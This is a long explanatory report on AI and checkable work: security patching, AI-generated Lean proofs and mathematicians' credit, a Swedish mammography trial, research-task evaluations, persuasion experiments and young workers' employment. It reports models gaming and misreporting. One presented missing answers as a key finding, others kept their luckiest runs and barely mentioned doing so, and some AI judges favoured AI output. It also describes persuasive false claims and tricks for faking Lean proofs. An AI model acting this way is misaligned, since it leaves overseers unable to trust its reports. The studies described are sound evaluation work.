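Attackers can use AI sooner than defenders because they need no one's permission, can discard failures, and can exploit a flaw revealed by an update before others have fixed it. The NCSC had forecast that by 2027 AI would almost certainly increase attacks on systems without the latest security fixes, and in November it reported something close to this.

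Defenders have advantages that take longer to appear. They can search their own code before releasing it, and one repair to PHP protects every site that installs it. AI companies also give defenders access first. OpenAI restricts its strongest security model to approved defenders, and PHP's maintainers use that model to check reports. This head start lasts only until cheap open models reach the same level.

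The evidence suggests that in the near future, defenders with their own security teams and automatic updates will have the advantage over attackers, but attackers will have the advantage over almost everyone else. When AI finds a flaw in a large company's product, the company repairs it, but a small business running an old version becomes easier to attack, because criminals can use the repair to find the flaw.

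Over a longer period, much depends on whether the supply of flaws runs down. Suppose programmers add 300 flaws a month to a large body of software and searchers find 10 percent of the existing ones each month. The number of flaws settles at 3,000, where repairs match additions. If AI doubles the rate of searching, the number falls toward 1,500. But if AI also doubles the amount of new code without making it safer, the number stays at 3,000. Maintainers then have to write 600 repairs a month instead of 300, and every operator has to install them.

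## Mathematics

A correct proof settles a theorem permanently, so mathematics should be among the most checkable kinds of work, but referees can spend months on a long proof and still miss a mistake. Proof assistants, programs that check proofs written as code, now do much of this work automatically.

### What a proof assistant checks

In Lean, a widely used proof assistant, a person or an AI system writes definitions, a theorem and a proof in a formal language. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier theorems. If the kernel accepts the proof, nobody needs to trust its author. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes an AI system that turned seven theorems from two research papers into about 27,000 lines of Lean code. To rely on the result, a mathematician has to read only the seven statements and the definitions they use.

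Authors can try to cheat by writing "sorry", which Lean accepts in place of a missing proof, by adding the desired conclusion as an axiom, or by redefining a term so that the theorem becomes trivial. A program called Comparator catches these tricks by comparing the submitted theorem with a trusted copy, allowing only standard axioms, and rechecking the whole proof with Lean's kernel.

Neither program can check whether the formal statement means what its author intended, as the *Lean Language Reference* warns. Lean's natural numbers, for example, have no negatives, so 2 − 3 equals 0. In ordinary arithmetic a − b + b always equals a, but with these numbers 2 − 3 + 3 equals 3. A careless translation could therefore let a machine "disprove" a true conjecture.

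Sometimes the original question is vague. The twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, and the answer to number 741 depends on what "density" means. An AI agent proved the claim under one definition and disproved it under another, and it remains open under a third. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) used 18 formal statements that AI had translated, and Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, checked each one against the original.

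Lean also doesn't check the explanation that people read. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) describes a chatbot that was given a wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original equals 1. When asked to put this argument into Lean, the chatbot found the correct factors and returned a valid proof, but the written argument was still wrong.

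Bastounis and colleagues found mismatches in a much more important case, OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time. One estimate in the written paper is stronger than its counterpart in the Lean code. The main theorem stands, but anyone who wants to reuse the stronger estimate has to check it by hand.

### What AI proved in 2026

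The Navier–Stokes proof settled one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. In October OpenAI released 372 results at once, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely fast algorithms can approximate the best answer to many optimization problems, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026). In November Anthropic proved the generalized Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers. It then proved that two classes of algebraic problems, VP and VNP, are different, and OpenAI released its own proof later the same day, according to Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

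### What a proof costs

Companies seldom disclose how many attempts a famous proof took. Adamczewski and Bloom provide better cost data because they gave five models the same 68 open problems and a limit of $300 each. Bloom chose problems that would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person solved them. An early version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, for $218 and $247, and the other models solved none.

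Including the 66 failures, the expected cost is roughly $10,000 per solution. Further attempts, some with larger budgets, raised the total to five solutions for more than $220,000, or about $44,000 each. Astra solved one of the five in all six attempts, for between $47 and $271. Most of the expense therefore came from not knowing in advance which problems the model could solve.

Easier problems cost far less. *OEIS Open* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 settled 30 percent of 492 lesser conjectures with a $50 limit on each, or at most $167 per conjecture settled. *Eureka* (2026) describes a public proving service that runs on an academic supercomputer and uses 17 cents of computing per problem from the Putnam, an undergraduate competition. Investors are also funding companies that build such systems.

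These figures leave out the work of understanding a proof. Suppose five mathematicians, each costing $3,000 a week, spend two weeks working through a proof that cost $10,000 to find. Understanding it costs $30,000, three-quarters of the $40,000 total. If finding the proof became free, the total would fall by only a quarter.

AI papers can take even longer to absorb. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist and Aaronson's wife, had worked toward proving the Unique Games Conjecture for as long as he had known her, but she found OpenAI's paper impossible to read without AI help. The day after the release, almost nobody had understood any of the 372 proofs.

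### Paid in priority

Theorems almost never have a price, because mathematicians usually publish their results for anyone to use. There are exceptions, such as the $1 million the Clay Mathematics Institute offered for each of seven famous problems and the smaller prizes Erdős offered for some of his. The economists Partha Dasgupta and Paul David explained in *Toward a New Economics of Science* (1994) how such a system can work. Whoever publishes a discovery first gets the credit, which leads to jobs, promotions and grants. This encourages researchers to publish quickly. The second person to find a result gets little, because the second discovery adds little. Since research is risky, scientists also need pay that doesn't depend on being first, and teaching salaries provide much of it.

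AI makes it riskier for a doctoral student to spend years on one problem. Suppose a student chooses a problem that takes three years, with a 60 percent chance of success. If AI has a 30 percent chance each year of solving it first, the student's chance of finishing with a new result falls to about 21 percent. A professor with a permanent job can bear that risk much more easily than a student who still needs their first permanent job.

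When proofs become easier to produce, employers also learn less from them about candidates. Suppose one candidate in ten is exceptional, and half of the exceptional candidates have proved a major theorem, compared with 2 percent of the others. A candidate who has proved a major theorem has a 74 percent chance of being exceptional. If AI raises those shares to 80 percent and 30 percent, the chance drops to 23 percent, even though every theorem is correct.

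At a Harvard meeting in October, 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry recommended changing what the profession rewards. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that theorems have driven hiring and promotion for decades. The group wants mathematicians to stop placing primary value on the first proof, especially when AI can produce it with little work. It also wants departments to credit clear explanations, new questions and formal libraries, as well as independent proofs and partial progress that overlap with AI's work. Credit for overlapping work would partly insure the student in the example.

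### More papers than reviewers can read

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions in each of 2025 and 2026. Its organizers write in *Explaining the New Policies* that AI lets people make progress on important problems without understanding them. For 2027, they limited each author to five papers, required submissions to be public and to name their authors, and asked for a video in which an author explains the work. Authors and reviewers may use AI but must disclose it.

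STOC's organizers expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, or perhaps many more without new rules. The conference's public list showed 1,665. Two similar conferences with earlier deadlines, SODA and ITCS, had grown by 50 and 66 percent. STOC may have grown faster because its authors could use newer models. Its rules may still have kept some papers out, but the count can't show how many.

If each paper needs three reviews, the committee's 99 members would each do about 50 reviews, up from 24 for 800 papers, unless they recruit outside help. Watching every video once would take about 700 hours, or seven hours per member, which is far less work than checking the proofs. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk alone. But a video is weaker evidence than a live conversation because an author can rehearse an explanation that AI wrote.

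### Who gets the credit

On September 11, twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). They accept that AI can solve major problems but argue that solving problems is a proxy for the real goal, understanding. They say companies that use famous problems as benchmarks rush to announce solutions without isolating the new ideas or properly citing earlier work. They also worry about students, who learn by working on problems that AI may now solve for them.

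More than 7,000 people signed within a week. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) that the objections "will not age well". Nguyen argues that standards of understanding have changed before. No single mathematician can fully absorb the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to thousands of pages, and it took a community to make sense of it. The comparison is fair for a single long proof but less convincing for 372 results released on one day, since a community can work through only so many at once.

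The earlier Leiden Declaration of June 2026, which grew out of a workshop in the Netherlands, asks companies to follow the standards expected of academic research (Leiden University, 2026). It also calls for more public computing as an alternative to the companies' systems (The Next Web). There is also a dispute over who can be listed as the author of a proof. OpenAI credits its Navier–Stokes paper to the company, in a note that Bastounis and colleagues quote, whereas STOC's call for papers requires every listed author to be human.

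The dispute matters because mathematicians' income depends on credit for their work. A company gains publicity when its system proves a theorem, but the people whose ideas the system recombined need academic jobs, and they lose part of their income if the paper fails to cite them. At $10,000 per solved problem, a well-funded department can also buy results that a poorer one can't. The theorist Lance Fortnow (2026) asks in *How Will We Judge?* whether hiring committees will end up rewarding access to the more expensive models.

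### Whether anyone can judge and pay for understanding

If correct theorems are plentiful, mathematicians should earn their living by understanding them and choosing what to prove next. This view predates AI. Collas (2026) argues in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* that proofs were always a by-product of mathematical work, and that the profession was mistakenly paid as if they were its product. But returns will shift to understanding only if employers can recognize it and someone pays for it.

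Recognizing exceptional candidates looks feasible. A group of theory faculty proposed that hiring committees consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, plus any number of earlier ones, and question candidates about them more thoroughly, for instance in a blackboard talk. In the example above, if exceptional candidates passed such an interview 90 percent of the time and others 10 percent, the chance that a successful candidate is exceptional would rise from 23 percent to 73 percent, about where it was before AI.

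Committees elsewhere already judge a few chosen papers. Sophie Huiberts, in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta*, cites Britain's national evaluation of universities and German and Dutch funding agencies. This removes the reward for writing many papers, but committees still couldn't tell from three excellent papers whether AI had produced the proofs, so they must rely mostly on the interview. Fortnow doubts the other evidence because candidates will word their AI disclosures carefully once committees use them, and AI seems to have written many recommendation letters.

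Thorough judging also takes a lot of expert time. In the First Proof project, which Adamczewski and Bloom describe, 30 experts reviewed 39 solutions for novelty and clarity as well as correctness. Their judgments were subjective, and the organizers would have to repeat the review for every new AI system.

Good explanations of proofs may not stay scarce, either. Gasarch (2026) reports in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* that Fortnow asked Claude for a better-written version of the Unique Games proof and got one. If AI can also write good expositions, departments may pay less for people who write them, though an expert still has to confirm that the new version is right and helps readers.

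Choosing problems is harder to judge. Bloom calls his selection of 68 problems a very personal and subjective judgment, and it can take years to learn whether a solved problem leads anywhere. Young mathematicians might therefore earn little from choosing well, because they need evidence of it before they apply for jobs. Adamczewski and Bloom tested only whether AI could solve problems, not how well it could choose them.

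There is little evidence on who bears the losses. *Fall Jobs Post 2026*, on the blog Computational Complexity, reports that universities with good finances are hiring theoretical computer scientists, while many others are cutting back or have frozen hiring. Fortnow, who wrote the post, expects the strongest students to find good positions and the next group to struggle. But this is an impression from job advertisements, and Fortnow also attributes the change to visa policy, research funding and falling enrollment, so AI's share is unknown.

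During a hiring freeze, Harvard's science departments opened at least five searches for faculty who would apply AI to their work (Gerstein and Mahajan, 2026, *Harvard Science Division Launches Five AI-Related Faculty Searches*). The dean of science had told department chairs that proposals for such faculty were their only chance of new positions in the next year. None of the positions the article describes is in pure mathematics.

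AI companies are another possible employer. The list of papers accepted for ITCS 2027 shows one theorist affiliated with both the University of California, Berkeley, and Anthropic, but there is little public information on how many mathematicians AI companies hire or what they pay them. A company also has less reason to pay for understanding than for proofs, because it gets publicity when a proof checker accepts its result, while the benefit of a clear explanation is spread among readers who pay nothing for it.

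## Radiology, research and other work whose quality is hard to check

A radiologist looks at a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, and decides whether to call the woman back for more tests. If she comes back, a biopsy shows within weeks whether she has cancer. If the radiologist clears her by mistake, the cancer may go undetected for a year or two, and the radiologist may be held responsible for missing it.

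Hospitals keep old mammograms with records of what later happened to the patients, so developers can check a program's readings of those images against known outcomes during training. They cannot immediately check its reading of a new patient's scan, because the outcome is not yet known.

### Breast screening in Sweden

In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because within five years, or perhaps ten, AI would read images better than they do. Those ten years have now passed. The best evidence on AI in breast screening comes from a randomized trial in Sweden (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*).

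In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram. A trial there tested using AI to give each scan a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and to mark suspicious spots for them, according to Lund University. *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, in The ASCO Post, reports that researchers assigned 53,043 women to this arrangement and 52,872 to ordinary double reading between April 2021 and December 2022.

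| | Radiologists with AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Cancers that screening found, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |

*The first two rows come from Diagnostic Imaging (2026) and the third from HealthDay (2026). The last row follows from the first and third.*

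With AI, screening found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only about 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared before the next screening, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the extra cancers would therefore have stayed hidden for at least another year or two. Some may have been dangerous cancers that AI caught early, which would save lives. Others may have been growing so slowly that they would never have harmed anyone, and treating those does harm. Gommers and colleagues found fewer aggressive or advanced cancers between screenings in the AI group, which suggests that at least some of the extra detections mattered. Comparing deaths from breast cancer would settle the question, but that will take many more years.

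Earlier results from the same trial showed a 44 percent cut in the radiologists' reading workload, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*. If every reading counts equally, about 88 percent of the scans went to one radiologist instead of two. The second reading had been a check on the first, so AI took over much of the checking, though a radiologist still read every scan.

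Nearly five years passed between the first woman's screening and the full results, which describe software from 2021. Equally good evidence about today's software would take about as long to gather, and by then that software would be out of date too.

### Why radiologists still have jobs

Lund University calls breast radiology a specialty in short supply. The United States also has a shortage of radiologists. Deena Mousa wrote in Works in Progress in 2025 that American training programs had offered a record 1,208 radiology positions that year and that vacancy rates were at a record high. Radiologists' average income was about $520,000, 48 percent more than in 2015. Consumer prices rose about 36 percent over the same period, so the real raise was about 9 percent.

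Radiologists spend much of their time on work other than reading scans. Mousa cites a 2012 study of three hospitals in which they spent only 36 percent of their time interpreting images. The Swedish trial tested AI only on breast screening, but if AI cut all image reading by 44 percent, radiologists' total hours per scan would fall by 16 percent. A 19 percent rise in the number of scans would then bring their total hours back to the original level. Doctors may order more scans if scans become cheaper and faster.

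Hinton told The New York Times in 2025 that his forecast had covered only image analysis, and that it was wrong on timing but not on direction. The Swedish results partly support this, since one radiologist with AI did at least as well as two without it. But his advice that students stay out of radiology also implied a forecast about jobs, and students who followed that advice in 2016 would have missed a decade of rising pay.

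Sweden pays for screening publicly, so a saving can't reach patients as a lower price. The lead author, Jessie Gommers, said in a statement quoted by AJMC that radiologists could use the freed time for other clinical work, which might shorten waiting times. Hospitals would then have more of their scarce working hours available. Some of the gain would go to the software's supplier, but the trial measured accuracy and workload, so it doesn't show how much.

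Removing the last radiologist would save the remaining reading time, but the hospital or the software supplier would then be liable for missed cancers. If an update made the software worse, a supplier that sells to a whole country would face all the claims at once, and it might not discover the problem for two years.

### Testing models on a research group's own work

Radiology readings can eventually be checked against a known answer, but for much office and research work the only standard is what an experienced colleague would accept. Epoch AI has tested models on tasks its own staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results as it would grade an employee's work.

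In October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average. They count that as failure because a manager would have rejected or sent back the work on every task. In a pilot experiment, for example, GPT-6 Astra set the output length limit so low that 22 percent of the runs returned no answer, then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models it was testing.

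Three weeks later Hong (2026) published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, which covers six models. None met Epoch's standard for employees on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center. In research tasks the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, though the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of general ability, which combines many benchmarks. An employer relying on benchmark scores would have missed this difference in the quality of real work.

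Partial success is less useful than it sounds because somebody has to find and repair the part that failed. Ai2 (2026), a research institute, had agents take a research idea all the way to working code and a written report. In spring 2026 its best agent completed 60 to 70 percent of the steps but finished only 3 percent of the projects perfectly. An agent with a 65 percent chance of getting each step right would finish about the same share of eight-step projects, while one with a 95 percent chance would finish 66 percent. Employers might therefore see little use in a model for years and then automate a task soon after the model becomes reliable. For example, Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and it now partly automates that step in its daily work.

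### Choosing experiments

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) found a result more favorable to AI in *TasteVal*. They define research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results, and measure the last two. In each of eight AI research tasks, the person or model being tested describes an experiment in words. A separate AI agent writes the code, runs it on a single Nvidia H100 chip and reports back, so the comparison does not depend on programming skill. The cycle repeats for up to 40 hours of computing.

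Twenty-four experts took part, at least two on each task, and models were compared with the best human attempt at each task. If that attempt needed 40 hours of computing to reach its final score and a model reached the same score in 20, the model counts as twice as efficient. By this measure, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An average run cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert paid $119 an hour.

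An efficiency of 2.3 means that the same result takes about 57 percent less computing. On one chip at $2.50 an hour, that saves at most $57. If a laboratory spent $10 million on experiments and the same advantage held, it would save about $5.7 million. Good choices are worth more when experiments are expensive, which is why AI companies care about this skill. But large experiments use thousands of chips in parallel, and Jaffe and Sherburn tested only one chip.

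They also built the tasks to be easy to check. Scoring usually takes less than ten minutes and has little noise, so a model can learn from each experiment whether its idea worked. For four of the tasks, they made a second version that hid the scoring method and gave no scores during the run. On this version, the efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0, an earlier model, fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times the experts', and the weaker Opus 4.5 fell from 0.14 to 0.057. The drop could be chance, since there were only four tasks, and the experts never tried the harder version and might have done worse on it too. Still, efficiency fell by more than half in both models, as one would expect if this kind of judgment depends on quick feedback.

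The best human experts were better at telling a real improvement from luck. They first measured how much the score varied between identical runs and then ignored any gain smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. None of the 540 official AI submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a genuinely new component, and neither did the experts' submissions. Most combined known methods, so the test gives little information about invention.

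In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) directly tested whether AI models can invent new methods. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 hours of chip time each to find a training method as good as one in a recent paper that neither had seen. Adjusted for training speed, the better result reached 15 percent of the paper's improvement. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the luckiest scores, which made their methods look better than they were, and they barely mentioned this in their reports. The researchers had to check every result themselves. Newer models that had probably seen the paper in training still failed to match it.

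### Turning judgment into a score

AI laboratories that want to train models on this kind of work need a score for each attempt. One approach is a written rubric, which replaces a hard question, such as whether a report is good, with many easier ones, such as whether it states the margin of error. Epoch's hand-marked rubrics were precise enough to separate two models that ordinary benchmarks rank as equals. But a rubric can reward the wrong thing. If a rubric for a legal memo gives one point for each of ten risks mentioned, a memo that lists all ten scores higher than one that explains the two that matter, even though the client would prefer the second. Fable 5.1 made a similar mistake at Epoch when it crammed so much information into a graph that the graph no longer communicated anything.

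Models can also become good at a published set of tasks without becoming equally good at the work those tasks represent. Mercor, a company that sells AI evaluations, compared scores on a public benchmark of tasks from 44 occupations with scores on its own new tasks. Claude Opus 5 fell from 85.6 to 62.9 percent and Claude Fable 5 from 78.6 to 65.3 percent. Harder tasks would explain why both scores fell, but they don't obviously explain why Fable 5 overtook Opus 5. The change in order might be due to training on material close to the public tasks.

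Someone has to apply a rubric, and a laboratory that scores millions of attempts will want an AI judge. These judges can work well when the rules are explicit. Jaffe and Sherburn used Opus 5.5 to search every run for broken rules, such as training on data reserved for scoring. People confirmed each case it flagged, but nobody knows how many it missed.

AI judges do worse on questions of taste. In August 2026, Anthropic published a benchmark of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, with experienced researchers' choice of the better proposal in each pair. Other researchers agree with those choices about 77 percent of the time. The best AI model agreed 60 percent of the time, and chance would give 50 percent. Hong found that the models preferred their own output to better work by people.

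That fault matters more for training than the low score does. If a judge makes random mistakes, they roughly cancel out over thousands of attempts, and the model still improves, though more slowly. A consistent preference doesn't cancel out, so a model trained on the scores of a judge that favors AI writing will produce more of what the judge favors, and its scores will rise whether or not the work gets better.

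Developers can also let agents practice in simulated workplaces with copies of a company's software, policies and records. Toloka, which sells training data, runs each of its simulated office tasks five times and checks the final state of every record against an expert's answer. Claude Fable 5 got 57.8 percent of the tasks right in all five runs, the best result among 28 models. A model that succeeds 90 percent of the time would get only 59 percent of tasks right in all five runs. In a Surge AI simulation that tests whether agents follow company policy through long tasks, the best model scored 52.3 percent. Both companies profit when laboratories believe that their models need more practice.

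Unlike a real office, a simulation can be repeated easily. But an expert has to write the right answer for each task beforehand, so the tasks tend to be those on which experts already agree. A simulated customer may also accept things that a real one wouldn't.

Records of past decisions cost less because the experts have already done the work. Journals, for example, have sorted research papers into better and worse for decades. Researchers trained models on such records in eight social sciences. The models then predicted which of four levels of journal a new research idea would reach, and they were right more often than the 25 percent expected from guessing. But a model trained on editors' decisions also learns the editors' fashions and mistakes.

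Mammograms can be checked against records of which women later had cancer. A program trained on radiologists' decisions would learn to miss the cancers they missed, but one trained on these records can learn to find them. Investment funds and drug companies also record how their decisions turned out, but much less often than a screening program does, and they don't learn what would have happened if they had chosen differently.

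### Raising money for a charity

Researchers can count the results of persuasion, even though it looks like a soft skill. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) hired 18 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm that had collected more than £800,000 for Save the Children. In the experiment reported in their paper, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, each participant had a text conversation with a canvasser, with Claude Opus 4.6, or with a chatbot about an unrelated subject, and then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity.

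Compared with the unrelated chat, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI raised them by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. The canvassers earned £140 an hour and competed for prizes of up to £1,000, so they had good reason to try.

Random assignment makes it possible to test sales approaches even though nobody can hold the same conversation twice with the same customer, which had made selling seem hard to automate. With nearly 2,900 participants, the researchers could compare averages, and a fundraiser could use the same method to find out which approach works best. The researchers had told the AI to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves, because an earlier experiment had found that approach effective. The study doesn't show that anyone trained the model on donations, so it is weaker evidence for verifier's law than a direct test would be.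 It does show that AI can quickly overtake professionals at a skill most people would have called human, once somebody can count the result.

Other experiments in the paper suggest that the advantage comes partly from how fast and how much the AI writes. The AI shifted people's opinions on political questions more than champion debaters did, but when the researchers limited it to human typing speed and message length, it did no better than debaters who had practiced against it. Without those limits, its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how far people changed their minds.

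False claims persuaded about as well as true ones, and participants could hardly tell them apart. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new decision to donate about four and a half months later. A charity that paid its AI supplier by the pound raised would be paying for the result that is easy to count, while the accuracy of the claims and the loyalty of the donors would go unchecked until a newspaper reported a false claim.

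### A lasting gap or a delay

The lack of quick feedback is a better argument for a lasting gap than the claim that taste can't be taught to a machine, which Axios' *AI's taste test* (2026) attributes to some AI enthusiasts and some critics. Reinforcement learning needs a score soon after each attempt, but the outcomes that matter in medicine, strategy and basic research come years later, if anyone can measure them at all. Laboratories have to train on substitutes, and every substitute so far has known faults. TasteVal offers some support for this argument. The models' efficiency has doubled every three months since December 2025, but the quality of their final results has doubled only about every 15 months since 2023, with no sign of speeding up.

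The blog post *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack* argues that judgment is the next capability AI will acquire. Its author once thought judgment depended on intuitions too hard to write down, and recent figures make the change of mind reasonable. The Remote Labor Index has people compare AI's work on real freelance projects with a professional's. The best model's share of acceptable projects rose from 2.5 to 15.8 percent by mid-2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Mollick (2026), who studies AI at work, writes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that Fable 5.2 is almost as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, though it still falls well behind people in parts of many tasks.

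TasteVal also gives a rough estimate of the delay. Hiding the score cut the models' efficiency by about half. If efficiency doubles every three months, a model without scores is about three months behind a model with them, or 14 months at the slower rate before December 2025. The estimate is based on four tasks that each had a hidden score, so it doesn't cover work for which nobody can construct a score.

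Which of the two readings is right therefore depends on whether the skill that models acquire on scored tasks carries over to unscored ones. So far it seems to carry over partly, with gains coming later than on checkable tasks. For work whose quality experts can agree on once they see it, such as a clear chart or a sound data analysis, a delay of a few years looks more likely than a lasting gap. Epoch's chart-making task suggests that the delay is already over for some of this work.

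Automation could take much longer where quality is hard to check, even if the models are good enough. A new screening program has to be tested on patients, which took nearly five years in Sweden, and a hospital will want a doctor who is accountable for the result. No such trial exists for research proposals. Researchers match one another's choices 77 percent of the time, so a machine that also reached 77 percent would look as good as they are. A machine that was better than they are might match them less often.

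## Employment across occupations, and the supply of future experts

If AI takes over checkable tasks first, demand for workers should weaken in every occupation where such tasks take up much of the workday. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink's ranking of tasks comes closest to a measure of checkability, but they have not yet tested it against employment. Other economists sort occupations by how much of the work AI can do, by whether people use AI to replace their effort or support it, and by whether the work consists of producing things or judging them. These groupings match checkability only roughly.

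### Young workers in exposed occupations

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), the Stanford payroll study that tracks young software developers, also covers other occupations. It uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for employers of more than 26 million US workers. The sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and contains 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month. The study sorts occupations into five groups by an AI exposure score. GPT-4 produced the scores in 2023 by rating whether AI could halve the time each task takes.

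| Group of workers | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| All workers | +6% |
| All ages, most exposed fifth of occupations | +4% |
| Aged 35 to 49, two most exposed fifths | about +10% |
| Aged 22 to 25, three least exposed fifths | about +10% |
| Aged 22 to 25, two most exposed fifths | about −11% |
| Aged 22 to 25, all occupations | −2% |

Employment of young workers in exposed occupations fell to 89 percent of its old level, while employment of other young workers rose to 110 percent. The exposed group is therefore 19 percent smaller than if it had kept pace (89/110 = 0.81). By the same measure, the shortfall was 15 percent in July 2025. Earlier versions of the study gave 13 and 16 percent, but those figures came from a model that adjusts for each firm's overall hiring, so they are not comparable. Experienced workers in the same occupations have no such gap,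 and there is no sign of job losses across the whole economy.

The gap in young people's employment between highly exposed occupations and others comes from hiring, not from more frequent job loss. Since 2022 workers have left their employers less often, and among the young this drop was at least as large in highly exposed occupations as in the others.

A general hiring slowdown could produce some of this even without AI. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* notes that hiring has slowed overall, which hurts all young workers. Exposed jobs more often require a degree, so people enter them at 22 or later, whereas a 23-year-old warehouse worker may have started at 19. A hiring freeze therefore reduces the number of young workers in exposed jobs faster. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues also find the gap among workers aged 18 to 21 and in occupations that seldom require a degree.

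Base pay has barely responded. Among people who stayed with one employer, real pay grew somewhat more slowly in jobs exposed to AI, at all ages, and starting pay for young recruits had no clear relationship with exposure. Employers may be slow to change wages, or AI may be pushing wages in both directions, since automating the easy part of a job leaves work that fewer people can do, which tends to raise pay, while automating the expert part tends to lower it. The records also leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in highly paid exposed jobs.

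### Replacing work or supporting it

Exposure scores don't measure whether AI replaces a worker or helps one. To distinguish the two, Brynjolfsson and colleagues use Anthropic's data on Claude conversations, which separate requests to do a task from requests for help with it. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower in occupations where the share of requests to do a task was one standard deviation higher. The difference was about 4 points at ages 26 to 30 and 2 points or less for older workers. Among workers over 40, employment grew slightly more in occupations with heavier use of AI for help.

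This pattern is the study's most direct evidence that AI is involved, because interest rates or remote work wouldn't obviously produce it. But the conversations took place while employment was already changing, so the lack of juniors may have caused the heavy use. A company that can't hire juniors may hand more tasks to Claude.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also divide occupations by the kind of knowledge they need. Textbooks and written procedures can teach codified knowledge, and the study measures it mainly by required schooling. Tacit knowledge comes from practice and mentoring, and they measure it by required experience and on-the-job training. Young workers' employment grew more slowly in occupations that need more codified knowledge, and experienced workers' employment grew faster in those that need more tacit knowledge.

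Codified work is not always checkable. A payroll clerk and a lawyer both apply written rules, but another clerk can confirm the payroll in minutes, while two good lawyers may disagree about a contract for years. The result for codified knowledge also disappears after the researchers control for the share of graduates in each occupation, while the result for tacit knowledge remains. The codified result may therefore reflect a weak market for graduates in general.

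### How much of the gap is due to AI

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and do not claim that AI caused them. The largest difficulty in attributing them to AI is education. In a version of the sample that begins in 2018, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 18 points behind the least exposed fifth. Controlling for the share of graduates reduces the gap to 9 points. The smaller estimate is better if young graduates are struggling for other reasons, such as schooling they missed in the pandemic. But if AI replaces what degrees teach, the control removes part of AI's effect, and the larger estimate is better.

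Exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the others between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, as the pandemic favored office work, and have since lost about 30. The first 13 points of that loss only reversed the pandemic boom. But the boom was over by November 2022, so it can't explain why the gap between the two groups kept widening for more than three years afterward.

The gap between 2022 and 2024 was 13 points in the payroll sample but smaller in national data. It was 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and the true figure could be zero. The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services and differ mainly in education, health care and public administration. A 2024 change in how the Census Bureau weights the survey accounts for part of the difference. The payroll sample overrepresents large firms, and some of the missing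 jobs may have moved to young companies outside it.

The results are not very sensitive to the choice of exposure score. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, rebuilt the score and found that the number of exposed workers depends heavily on how much credit is given to tasks that AI could speed up only with software nobody has built yet. These tasks usually get half credit, and no data can settle whether that is right. But when Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated their analysis with five other scores, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth had fallen by 10 to 13 percent each time.

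### A decline that began before AI

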